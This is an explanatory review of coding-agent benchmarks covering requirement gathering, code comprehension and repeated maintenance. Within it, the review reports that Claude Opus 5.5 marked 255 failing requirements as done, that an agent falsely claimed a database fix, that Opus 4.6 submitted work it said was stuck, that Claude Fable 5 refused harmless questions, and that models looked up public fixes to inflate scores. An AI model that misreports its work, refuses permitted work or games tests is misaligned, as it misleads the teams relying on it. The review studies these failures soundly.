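- The agent looks through the project board, old chats, earlier code submissions and several versions of the documents. One document might call for plain text files, while a later chat mentions spreadsheets.
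- It asks the colleagues responsible. On average, six of them hold requirements for an assignment. A colleague may answer or ask the agent to wait.
- It writes and tests the code, then leaves a note saying what it has finished. It has eight hours for the whole assignment.
- The benchmark runs tests that the agent has never seen. The assignment counts as complete only if all of them pass.

The assignments are also large. Their reference solutions add an average of almost 3,000 lines of code in 60 files, compared with 107 changed lines in four files for SWE-bench Pro.

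The table shows the three best of the eleven models. The middle column gives the share of fail-to-pass tests that each model passed. These tests check the new work.

| Model | Fail-to-pass tests | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent its colleagues no messages, so it obtained only about 2% of the requirements they held.

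### Why most of the work is not enough

An agent can pass most of an assignment's tests and still not complete it. If an assignment has *n* requirements and the agent meets each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, it meets all of them with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.63, that is about 10% for five requirements and 1% for ten.

The 10% is close to the real completion rates only because the example has five requirements. The 63% is also a share of tests rather than requirements, and several tests may check the same requirement. Above all, failures are unlikely to be independent. An agent that misunderstands how a program stores its data may fail every requirement that involves the data. When failures cluster like this, an agent can complete more assignments while passing the same average share of tests. In the extreme case, it could complete 63% of the assignments and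 fail every test in the others.

The simple formula can be badly misleading, as an additional experiment in SWE-CoWork shows. GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving received all the requirements at the start, so they didn't have to ask anyone. Both passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests, which took Astra to almost 79%, but neither completed any more assignments than before. With five independent requirements, the formula predicts that Astra's completion rate would triple, from 10% to 31%.

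The most likely explanation is that nearly every assignment contains something the agent can't build even when it knows exactly what to build. If an agent goes from meeting six of ten requirements to meeting eight, it passes more tests but still fails the assignment. Faulty tests could have the same effect, since one impossible test makes the whole assignment impossible, and OpenAI's audits found many such tests in other benchmarks. Chance may also have hidden a small improvement, because a few assignments more or less noticeably change a total of eight, but it could hardly have hidden a rise to 31%.

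Astra failed about 37% of the tests when it had to ask for the requirements and about 21% when it already had them. So not knowing the requirements explains somewhat less than half of its failed tests and almost none of its incomplete assignments.

Agents can do much better at coordinating with colleagues when the job doesn't involve writing thousands of lines of code. *ORGWorld*, by Wong (2026), simulates 56 nine-hour days of office work, each with 15 colleagues. The agent has routine duties and a project that includes steps only colleagues can carry out, and new events keep changing its priorities. A day counts as solved only if the agent completes every duty and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

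The two results aren't directly comparable, because Fable 5.2 is newer than the leading models in SWE-CoWork and the work is different. But they make it hard to argue that agents generally can't deal with colleagues or keep track of several obligations for a day.

### Unanswered questions and false reports

SWE-CoWork examines in detail where requirements got lost in Claude Opus 5.5's runs. When the model had a question about an item on the project board, it asked the responsible colleague first 93% of the time. But it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held.

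These figures are compatible because the 93% covers only the items the model asked about. When colleagues asked the model to wait for an answer, it never came back to the question in 153 of 450 cases (34%). The developers in Ko and colleagues' study also often had to put off questions, so remembering to return to them is a normal part of the job.

The agent had other requirements but failed to implement them correctly. Of the failed tests that the researchers could link to a requirement, 56% involved one of these. In 49 runs, the agent stopped before finishing the assignment.

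In its final notes, Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. A failed test doesn't show that the model knew its report was false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported fixing a database's setup, but its new routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run because each block of instructions began with a comment. The agent discovered this only after the user challenged it.

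An inaccurate report affects the team the same way whether or not the agent believed it. A manager who reads that five features are finished may promise them to a customer, and a reviewer may check only the parts listed as unfinished. An agent that completes 60% of the work and says so accurately could be more useful than one that completes 70% and reports that everything is done, but the second agent would have a higher resolve rate.

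The analysis is limited because it covers only one model in this detail and relies on another language model (GPT-6 Astra) to classify the agent's behavior. The researchers also call the links they found between behavior and results exploratory.

### Knowing when to ask

In SWE-CoWork, agents work in a company full of people they can question, which is a hint that they may need to ask. A coding agent on a programmer's computer may get no such hint and has to decide for itself whether a request is clear enough to act on.

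*Ambig-SWE* (2025) tests how well agents find out what to build, using the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. In one setting, the agent receives the full issue. In another, it receives only a summary and can't ask questions. In a third, it receives the summary and can question a language model that plays the user and has the full issue. The agents asked questions only when the researchers instructed them to interact.

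An agent that asks about everything would be a nuisance, so *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, measures both how many gaps an agent asks about and how many of its questions are useful. Half of its 300 tasks come from SWE-bench Pro, and the other half require writing database queries.

People edited each task to contain three to five "blockers", gaps the agent can't fill by searching or guessing. About 42% are missing facts, such as the value a program should use when it can't read its input. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions. For example, one task requires the program to show only the strongest confidence rating for each security flaw, but also to keep every applicable rating.

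Many of these gaps become visible only once the agent starts working. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, and about 11% when it had only the task description. An agent required to ask all its questions before starting would therefore miss most of the blockers.

The benchmark combines recall and precision into a score called Ask-F1. Recall, *R*, is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking. Precision, *P*, is the share of its questions that concern a blocker. Ask-F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low if either quantity is low. For example, an agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%.

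The table gives the results for the software tasks. A model solved a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

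The sharp drop in the middle columns partly results from the benchmark's design. An agent has to resolve every blocker to solve a task, so one that asks about a third of them will solve very few tasks. The benchmark also includes only tasks that models could hardly ever solve without asking, while many gaps in everyday work are less serious. The recall figures are better evidence of a weakness, because the models asked about little more than a third of the blockers at best, even though they had a tool for asking.

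The GPT models mostly failed by going ahead on a wrong assumption, without detecting that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often did detect the gap, but in 45% of one category of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

Training may fix much of this. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real blocker, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and an additional reward based on the share of blockers found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more of the tasks it hadn't trained on. Training only on database tasks also improved performance on software tasks, and vice versa, so the model had learned more than what to ask about in one field.

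All four models in the table are also several generations old. Claude Opus 5.5's 64% in SWE-CoWork is much higher than Claude Opus 4.6's 34.6% here, but the two benchmarks have different definitions of what a model needs to find out, so the gap is only weak evidence of improvement.

*SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tests agents with a simulated user who does more of the talking. The user starts with incomplete instructions and reveals more as the work proceeds, while inspecting the agent's files, criticizing them and asking for revisions. The conversation continues until the user has conveyed the whole goal. The agent succeeds if its code then passes the original task's tests. The interactive format roughly halved the resolve rates of the strongest models.

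The JetBrains researchers saw little change in resolve rates when they split task descriptions into three messages, but they fixed those messages in advance. In SWE-INTERACT, the agent has to work out the goal from a changing conversation and may have to redo finished work. The models recovered most of what the user wanted, but missing one requirement is enough to fail a task. Some of the revisions also made the code cleaner, which the resolve rate doesn't measure.

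### How simulated colleagues differ from real ones

All these results depend on language models that simulate people. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), 16 users of coding agents each provided a recorded session and judged a simulation of themselves that replayed part of it with three agents. They marked 49% of the simulated replies as "Sounds like me", 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them. Five found the simulation wordier or more formal than they were, and three said it kept insisting on a point they would have dropped.

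This is a fairly good result for exchanges of up to three turns with a user whose earlier messages were available to copy. It is weaker evidence about a company of 26 invented colleagues. Cornelißen points out that SWE-CoWork didn't test whether real people would have answered differently.

The differences between simulated and real colleagues could make a benchmark too easy or too hard. A simulated colleague never gets tired of questions, so an agent loses nothing by interrupting it ten times. But the simulated human in HiL-Bench replies "irrelevant question" to any question that doesn't target one of the prepared blockers, whereas a real colleague might answer it or mention something the agent hadn't thought to ask about.

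How much an agent should ask also depends on the user. One of the simulated users in *SWE-DIVE* (2026), the "Vague Requester", gives broad instructions and leaves most decisions to the agent. Questions that another user would expect may annoy this one. *SWE-Together* (2026) tries to account for these differences by building each simulated user from a recorded session. The simulated user intervenes only under conditions taken from that session, and the benchmark records how much correction each agent needs.

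Disagreement between people is harder to simulate. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which covers office work more broadly, has a task in which the agent is a financial analyst preparing figures for the board. The head of marketing, who outranks the agent but can't give it orders, wants it to say that a customer acquisition cost of $1,840 is wrong and change it before she writes to the chief executive at 10:00. The colleague who knows how the company calculates the figure is in a meeting until 11:00 and afterwards confirms that $1,840 is right. An agent fails one of the task's checks if it answers "Most likely yes" when the head of marketing presses it at 9:45.

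The task shows whether an agent gives in to pressure. It doesn't test negotiation, because the head of marketing presses twice, using scripted messages that don't change with the agent's replies. An engineer might offer to show the cost calculated both ways, and the head of marketing might agree.

In the coding benchmarks, the right answer also exists before the agent asks. HiL-Bench accepts a blocker only if it has a single unambiguous resolution. SWE-CoWork's colleagues can give conflicting information, but its tests already specify the outcome. The user in SWE-INTERACT can criticize a patch but can't decide to want something else after seeing it. Real requirements often change this way. A sales manager who wants exports by Friday and a security engineer who wants every export approved may settle on a version that neither had in mind at the start, so nobody could have written the tests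 for it in advance.

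## Reading and explaining existing code

Once engineers know what to build, they have to work out how the existing program behaves before they can change it safely. Two widely cited studies suggest that this takes well over half their time, and understanding existing code is the most common specific request in SWE-chat. A few benchmarks now test how well agents do it.

### Inferring comprehension from pauses

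*Measuring Program Comprehension* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2018) recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 78 professional developers at two Chinese outsourcing companies for two weeks. On average, the developers spent 57.6% of the recorded time on comprehension, 24.0% on navigation, 5.0% on editing and 13.4% on other activities.

No program can log understanding directly, so the researchers inferred it. Their software split each developer's activity into bursts, starting a new one after any pause of more than a second. It counted typing as editing and clicking through a list of files as navigation. It counted reading a program's output, scrolling without clicking, and every pause of between one second and five minutes as comprehension.

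Minelli, Mocci and Lanza (2015) had developed this method for *I Know What You Did Last Summer*, the source of the often-cited 70% figure. That figure is a share of the time in recorded code-editor sessions, and pauses account for 65.5 of the 70 percentage points. The method therefore counts a ten-second pause to choose a variable name as "understanding", along with four minutes spent looking at a phone. Minelli and colleagues mention the phone problem. They expected time spent reading documentation outside the editor, which their method doesn't count as understanding, to offset it, but they hadn't checked this.

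Their sample was also small, with 197 hours of recordings from 18 developers, one of whom supplied over half of the 738 sessions. Xia and colleagues say it contained over 700 hours, apparently confusing sessions with hours.

The 58% figure is based on far more data. Xia and colleagues also had two developers review eight hours of video of their own work, and the developers' labels matched the software's percentages to within a quarter of a percentage point. But the 58% is a share of active time at the computer, which excludes meetings. The recordings average 40 hours per developer over ten working days, or about four hours a day, close to the 4.3 hours in the monitoring study by Meyer and colleagues. Comprehension therefore took about 2.3 hours a day, or 29% of an eight-hour day. In a survey, developers would probably report most of those hours as coding, bug fixing or code review, because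 they usually read code to do something else.

Some of this reading was slow because the code was poor. Of 200 examined sessions in which a developer spent more than 20 minutes on comprehension, 46% involved missing or inadequate comments. One piece of code read five files through variables named `br1` to `br5`, and developers kept going back to check which file each variable referred to.

### Grading an answer with a rubric

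*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scale AI benchmark of 284 tasks that professional engineers wrote for 18 open-source repositories. The agent answers a question about existing code in 124 tasks, writes tests in 90 and refactors code in 70.

One question concerns SimpleLogin, a service that forwards email through aliases to hide a user's real address. The agent has to explain why replies sometimes reach the wrong user. The reason is that the database can hold two contacts with the same reply address, and the program uses whichever it finds first. An agent can discover this by reading the code, but a full answer also needs evidence from running the program:

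- It must show that nothing prevents duplicate addresses and that the program picks one of the matching contacts arbitrarily.
- It must trace several replies to the same address that lead to different contacts and eventually to a different user.
- It must observe a reply that matches no contact and describe how the message bounces.

GPT-5.4 started the application's database, created two contacts with the same reply address and sent four replies. It reported where each reply went, including one that reached a different user after the model deleted a contact. But it never tried an address with no match, so it failed the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the cause in the code but sent only one reply, and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't run the program.

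For each question, the engineers wrote a rubric of yes-or-no criteria, with an average of 10.5 per question. Claude Opus 4.5 judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the agent gets credit only if the answer meets them all.

The judge usually agrees with human graders. In a check of 200 judgments, their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But when an answer has to pass every criterion, even a judge that wrongly rejected only 2% of satisfied criteria would fail about a fifth of perfect answers.

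As in SWE-CoWork, the all-or-nothing rule hides partial success. GPT-5.4 identified why SimpleLogin misdirected replies, but it scored the same on that task as an agent that could not identify the cause.

### Writing tests and refactoring

The other SWE-Atlas tasks test comprehension less directly. To write a useful test, an agent has to know what the code should do and how it could go wrong. The benchmark checks that the agent's tests pass on the working code and fail when the relevant functions are replaced with stubs that do no real work. It also uses a rubric to check whether the tests cover the required cases.

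GPT-5.4 failed one of these tasks, on the document manager paperless-ngx. It had to test a function that processes incoming email, and the benchmark's stub for that function did nothing and returned 0. GPT-5.4 tested a case in which the program had already seen all the messages, so the correct result was also 0 and the test passed whether or not the function worked. The reference solution tests cases in which something should change, such as marking unread messages as read.

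In the refactoring tasks, tests check that the program still behaves as before, and a rubric checks that the agent restructured it. One task is to move SimpleLogin's code for deleting a domain into a separate function. The rubric requires the agent to call the new function from the old location and remove four imports that the old file no longer needs. In one comparison, every model passed the tests on 60% to 80% of the refactoring tasks, but the share that met the rubric was about 15 to 40 percentage points lower. A common fault was copying code into a new module without removing the original.

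### Scores and rankings

The table gives results from Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* leaderboards, which Scale AI maintains. The question-answering scores are from October 2026, the test-writing scores from November and the refactoring scores from June.

| Model | Questions | Writing tests | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.2% | 62.2% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.0% | 67.0% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 50.7% | – |
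| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.3% | 49.6% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.0% | 53.7% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 42.6% | 44.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.3% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.0% | 55.6% | 54.8% |

The margins of error are five to seven points, so the top three models are level on questions. Fable 5's 39.0% is misleadingly low because the model often refused harmless questions that triggered its security filters, and Scale AI counted each refusal as a failure.

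The leading models rank differently here than on patch tasks. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 and 24 points higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash. On SWE-Atlas, Astra and Fable 5.1 scored about the same on questions. On writing tests, Fable 5.1 scored 16 points higher than Astra, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored slightly higher than Astra, though within the margin of error. Differences in harness may explain some of the change in ranking.

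Rankings in the three categories agree more closely when the models come from different generations. When Raghavendra and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.7 on 30 tasks of each kind, every release improved on the previous one in all three categories. A new generation that scores higher on a patch benchmark is therefore probably better at reading code too, but the benchmark is a poor guide to which of the current leading models reads code best.

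Some scores may also be inflated because the tasks are public. Scale Labs changed the test-writing tasks after models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 began looking up the projects' own fixes online. Mercor's *SWE Atlas – Codebase QnA Extended* adds 50 private questions. The highest score on them is 40.0%, compared with the 52.7% Mercor reports for the 124 public questions. The private questions may be harder, and with only 50 of them, the gap could be due to chance.

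### Questions from real developers

*RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 questions from GitHub Discussions, a forum where developers ask about a project. The questions cover 50 repositories that average 380,000 lines of code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each accepted answer into a checklist of one to four items. The items are worth nine points in total, and a tenth point is for clarity. An incomplete answer earns partial credit, unlike in SWE-Atlas.

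GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 20 models tested, with 62.7% of the points, but no model answered more than 27.5% of the questions perfectly. GPT-5.2 earned the clarity point on 85% of questions but only 60% of the points for content. This is a problem for anyone learning about unfamiliar code from such answers, because a clear answer with a fact missing looks much like a complete one. The newest models in the study date from early 2026, so current ones may do better.

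Like a gold patch, a checklist based on one accepted answer can penalize a good alternative. An answer about a project called Pulse lost points for omitting the second of two solutions, although the developer who asked may have needed only one.

SWE-QA, by Peng, Shi and colleagues (2026), is another benchmark of questions about whole repositories. Its judge compares each answer with a reference and gives five general ratings. Yang and colleagues graded answers from three models with both general ratings and checklists, five times each. Claude Opus 4.5's score varied by 8.3 points between runs with general ratings and by 3.2 points with checklists. With general ratings, the Pulse answer scored 50% in one run and 90% in another, because the judge first treated a claim as contradicting the reference and later as useful detail.

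General ratings also produced higher scores than the checklists did, with GPT-5.2 getting 91.3% from the ratings and 76.3% from the checklists. Both figures probably come from a subset of RepoProbe's questions, since the model scored 62.7% on the full set. A high score on SWE-QA could therefore reflect lenient grading as much as good answers.

Agents get some questions wrong because they never find the relevant code. *RepoNav* (2026) describes a tool that helps agents move between related files. The tool raised SWE-QA scores most on "why" questions that need evidence from several files. But better search can't fix every mistake. When three leading models gave low-scoring answers on RepoProbe, they had found the right code but misinterpreted it in an average of 33% of cases, and had missed relevant files in 19%.

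### Whether a correct patch proves understanding

Separate tests of comprehension may seem unnecessary if an agent can't repair a program without understanding it. To solve a SWE-bench task, an agent has to find a few lines among hundreds of thousands, work out what is wrong with them and change them without breaking anything else. A working patch is also harder to fake than a plausible explanation.

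A successful repair is good evidence that an agent understood the code, but only as much of it as the repair required, which may be very little. Yang and colleagues point out that bug reports often include error messages or file names that lead almost directly to the fault. An agent may also remember the fix from training, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified.

A patch can do what the user asked without solving the user's problem. In one RepoProbe question, a developer asked whether a new setting could let users choose where a program saves its logs. The developer wanted this because the program crashed on Windows when it tried to create a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) without the necessary privileges. GPT-5.2 gave a detailed plan for adding the setting, which would not have fixed the crash. The maintainer's solution was to copy the file instead of linking to it. A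 patch that followed GPT-5.2's plan would have passed a test that checked only whether the new setting existed.

Yang and colleagues call this tendency to propose changes before understanding the system "edit bias". It accounted for 10% of GPT-5.2's low-scoring answers and 24% of Gemini 3 Pro's.

A correct patch doesn't show that an agent can explain the code to the people who will maintain it. SWE-Atlas and RepoProbe come closer to testing this, but they mainly check whether an answer contains certain facts. Neither has an engineer read the explanation and then try to change the program.

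Passing the tests also doesn't show that the agent can predict side effects. Suppose an agent fixes a bug in how Python handles log files by overwriting the old backup. The tests may pass, but a company that collects those backups every morning could lose data. An engineer who knew how people use the component would probably raise this risk before merging the patch. In the refactoring tasks, even the best model left some necessary files unedited in a considerable share of attempts, which suggests that agents overlook consequences elsewhere in a program.

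An agent can also be wrong about part of a program that its patch doesn't depend on. The patch will still pass its tests, and the mistake may show up only when someone asks the agent about that part or has it make another change. Questions can expose such mistakes, but SWE-Atlas and RepoProbe don't test whether an agent notices them itself or warns the user that it is unsure.

### Why human reading time may be a poor guide

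People spend a long time on comprehension partly because they read slowly, so the 58% figure doesn't show that comprehension is difficult for agents. In the long sessions that Xia and colleagues studied, developers often had to refine web searches and open one result after another. An agent can search an entire repository in seconds. GPT-5.4 ran hundreds of commands while working on SWE-Atlas questions, and the questions and test-writing tasks cost about $1.90 each on average.

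The figures for human engineers help estimate how much of their time agents could save by reading code for them. They don't measure how well agents read code, but benchmark scores suggest rapid progress from a modest level. The best score on SWE-Atlas questions rose from 40.8% in May 2026 to 63.2% in October. But agents can't get facts that nobody wrote down by reading faster, such as the reasons for design decisions that the Microsoft developers in Ko and colleagues' study had to get from coworkers.

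## Changing the same program again and again

Most programs change many times after their first release, and each change builds on earlier ones. Researchers who want benchmarks to reflect this often cite the cost of maintenance. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 60% to 80% of a program's lifetime cost, and other estimates reach 90%.

### What the cost figures count

In an early survey, published in 1980, Lientz and Swanson asked managers of 487 data-processing departments how their staff divided their time. The managers estimated that maintenance took about half of it. About 42% of that maintenance was enhancements for users and a little over a fifth was repairing faults, so repairs took only about a tenth of the staff's time.

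The survey counted a department's working hours, not the cost of one program over its life. Maintenance makes up more of a program's total cost as the program ages. If a program costs $1 million to write and $150,000 a year to maintain, maintenance is 60% of the total after ten years and 82% after thirty.

The higher figures have weaker support. Chen and colleagues cite Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* for their 60% to 80%, but Brooks's rule of thumb is that maintaining a widely used program typically costs at least 40% as much as developing it. That would make maintenance at least 29% of the total. A common source for 90% is a 2000 article by Len Erlikh, which cites informal industry polls on what companies spend to operate and maintain old systems. That spending includes operating costs, such as running the computers, that aren't maintenance.

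Fixing a bug in an existing project is maintenance, so these figures are also a poor argument against SWE-bench. But SWE-bench doesn't test a series of changes to the same program.

### The cost one change leaves for the next

An agent might write a search tool for Python files that passes all its tests but has Python-specific code scattered throughout. The problem appears only when someone asks for JavaScript support and the agent has to rewrite most of the program. Engineers call this kind of delayed problem technical debt. SWE-bench can't measure it, because each task ends after one patch and the next task starts from human-written code.

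Larger tasks don't solve this problem. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) has 48 tasks, each covering all the changes between two releases of a Python project. The reference solutions edit 21 files on average, and the best model resolved only 25% of the tasks. But the agent starts each task from human-written code and is graded on one final patch, so it never has to build on code it wrote for an earlier release.

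### Extending the agent's own code

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) make agents build on their own work. The benchmark has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. The agent writes the first version from scratch. At each later checkpoint it receives a new specification and its own earlier files, but not the earlier conversation.

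The specifications describe only how the program should behave from the outside, so the agent chooses the internal structure. Hidden tests then check that behavior, including everything earlier checkpoints required. One problem, `code_search`, has five checkpoints:

1. Search Python files for exact text or a text pattern.
2. Support JavaScript and C++ as well.
3. Search by the structure of the code, with placeholders that can stand for any expression.
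4. Add more precise rules for selecting code, and automatically fix what the search finds.
5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

In one solution, a function had grown to 117 lines by the last checkpoint. It contained separate branches for each kind of search rule, chained together inside one loop.

Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity is in functions like this. It relies on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function without branches has a complexity of 1, and each "if" or loop adds one. A function's "mass" is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

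For example, a function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200. If the program also has five functions with a complexity of 5 and 16 lines, each has a mass of 5 × 4 = 20. Erosion is then 200/300, or 0.67. If the agent splits the large function into four, each with a complexity of 6 and 25 lines, erosion falls to zero, although the program contains about as many branches as before.

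Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match at least one of 137 patterns of needlessly long code, such as storing a value in a variable that the program uses only once.

None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. This measure is strict, because a mistake at the second checkpoint counts against every later one until the agent repairs it. GPT-5.5 solved 28.1% of checkpoints when only the tests for the current checkpoint counted.

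Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%, and the average cost per checkpoint more than doubled from start to end. In a problem called `forge`, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, which one shared function could have replaced.

### Human code and newer models

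For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects. The human projects averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, while the agents' programs averaged 0.68 and 0.44. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects where the researchers could measure a trend. Verbosity rose in 68% of them, not far below the agents' 75.5%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Nobody had people solve the same problems, and the agents' instructions told them that a program meeting the specification was "all you need to do". Some of the verbosity patterns also came from wasteful code that agents wrote, so they may detect wasteful code by agents better than wasteful code by people.

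Snorkel AI, which helped fund *SlopCode Bench*, includes newer models on its leaderboard for the benchmark. The table shows results from November 2026, with GPT-5.5 for comparison. The leaderboard didn't yet list Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model and effort setting | Checkpoints solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
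| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |

GPT-6 Astra solved only three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5, so the best solve rate has barely improved. Verbosity has improved more, and Astra's score of 0.16 is below the human average. Erosion remains well above the human average for every model in the table. Opus 5.5's code was much less eroded at the higher effort setting, but the model cost four times as much to run and solved slightly fewer checkpoints.

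### Preventing erosion

Orlanski and colleagues also tried telling agents to write cleaner code. In one prompt, they warned against oversized functions, unnecessary checks and long chains of branches. This reduced GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the model solved 18 checkpoints instead of 29. The published results include only one run per prompt, so chance may explain part of that drop. In most cases the code started out cleaner but still got worse from one checkpoint to the next.

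Repeated measurements work much better than instructions alone. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026), a program checked the code each time an agent changed it and listed every changed function with a complexity above 6. Agents in a control group received the same instructions without the measurements. On SlopCodeBench, the feedback kept average erosion at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. GPT-6 Luna's final erosion was 0.70 without the measurements and almost zero with them.

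Much of this improvement came from splitting functions, as in the example above. When Chapados and colleagues took functions that were called only once and merged them back into the calling code, just 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion remained for three of the four models. But with the same three models, the agents also simplified some code, reducing the total number of branches by 14% to 21%.

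The cleaner code wasn't more correct. Agents given feedback on both complexity and test coverage passed 1.7 percentage points fewer of the hidden tests on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Chapados and colleagues suggest that the programs may be too small for good structure to help. They also note that many failures, such as those caused by misreading the specification, occur in code that is already simple.

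### Successive changes to real projects

In SlopCodeBench, agents write small programs from scratch. SWE-CI instead uses the histories of 68 real Python projects. In each of its 100 tasks, agents start from an old version of a project and work toward a later one, on average 233 days and 71 recorded changes ahead. An "architect" agent looks at the tests the current code fails and writes up to five requirements. A "programmer" agent then edits the code, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

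Most of the 20 models tested broke a previously passing test at some point in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half of the tasks. But Chen and colleagues do not let either agent run the tests, which programmers would normally do before submitting a change. Agents would probably break fewer tests if they could run them first.

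*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared successive changes with isolated ones. It divided the histories of seven projects into 98 development goals. Agents scored above 80% when they started each goal from the correct code, but at most 38% when they continued from their own. The agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate, while the damage to existing features accumulated.

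These results don't explain why agents do worse on their own code. That code may be badly structured and hard to change, or it may contain bugs that nobody has fixed. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to separate these explanations in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They built sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later task twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from their own.

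Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code. The gap was 14.0 points when the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass. In two-thirds of cases, the agent's code already failed some of those earlier tests, and the agent almost never fixed those failures. In the remaining cases, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers'. After excluding tasks that earlier changes had already solved, the difference was 2.7 points in favor of the agents' code, which was within the margin of error.

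One sequence of tasks involved a Python library that reads patches. The agent first had to add a function for reading a patch from text. Its function lost the line-ending characters when it split the text into lines, so it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to make another part of the library accept text. The agent copied the faulty method and failed again when it started from its own code, but it used the developers' method and passed when it started from theirs.

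The agents couldn't see the tests they were failing. In a real project, the tests for a new feature normally stay in the repository, so a later agent could run them and notice the problem. The study therefore probably overstates how often such bugs would go unfixed, at least in projects with good tests.

### Whether erosion predicts later trouble

Orlanski and colleagues found almost no relationship between erosion and the pass rate at the next checkpoint. If erosion makes programs harder to change, agents should fail more often after it rises, but the correlation was −0.02, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Erosion was slightly better at predicting the cost of the next checkpoint, with a correlation of 0.17, but the program's number of lines was a much better predictor, at 0.50.

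Pan and colleagues also tested whether six properties of an agent's earlier change, including its size and complexity, explained later failures. None did, but they had only 36 failures to analyze.

Agent-written code can pass its tests and still cause problems later. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026), researchers removed the contents of some functions in existing programs and had agents rewrite them. They kept only the versions that passed all the existing tests, then gave agents the same follow-on task on the rewritten and original code. Agents did worse on the rewritten code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points.

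Standard complexity measures mostly failed to explain this gap. The clearest predictors were subtle differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. For example, the original function might report an error when it receives an empty file, while the rewritten one returns an empty result. Both could pass the existing tests, but a later feature might depend on the error.

This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that agents' code causes no extra trouble once it passes the earlier tests. But Patel and colleagues used older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The original code may also have had an unfair advantage, because a model that memorized it in training may have memorized the next fix too. Both studies suggest that what the inherited code does affects the next agent's work more than how complex the code looks.

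People may have more trouble with eroded code than agents do, but none of these experiments had engineers continue an agent's work. Patel and colleagues left this out because they would have had to recruit many developers. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), a plan for a large study of agent-written code, calls the long-term effects on maintainability "largely unexplored".

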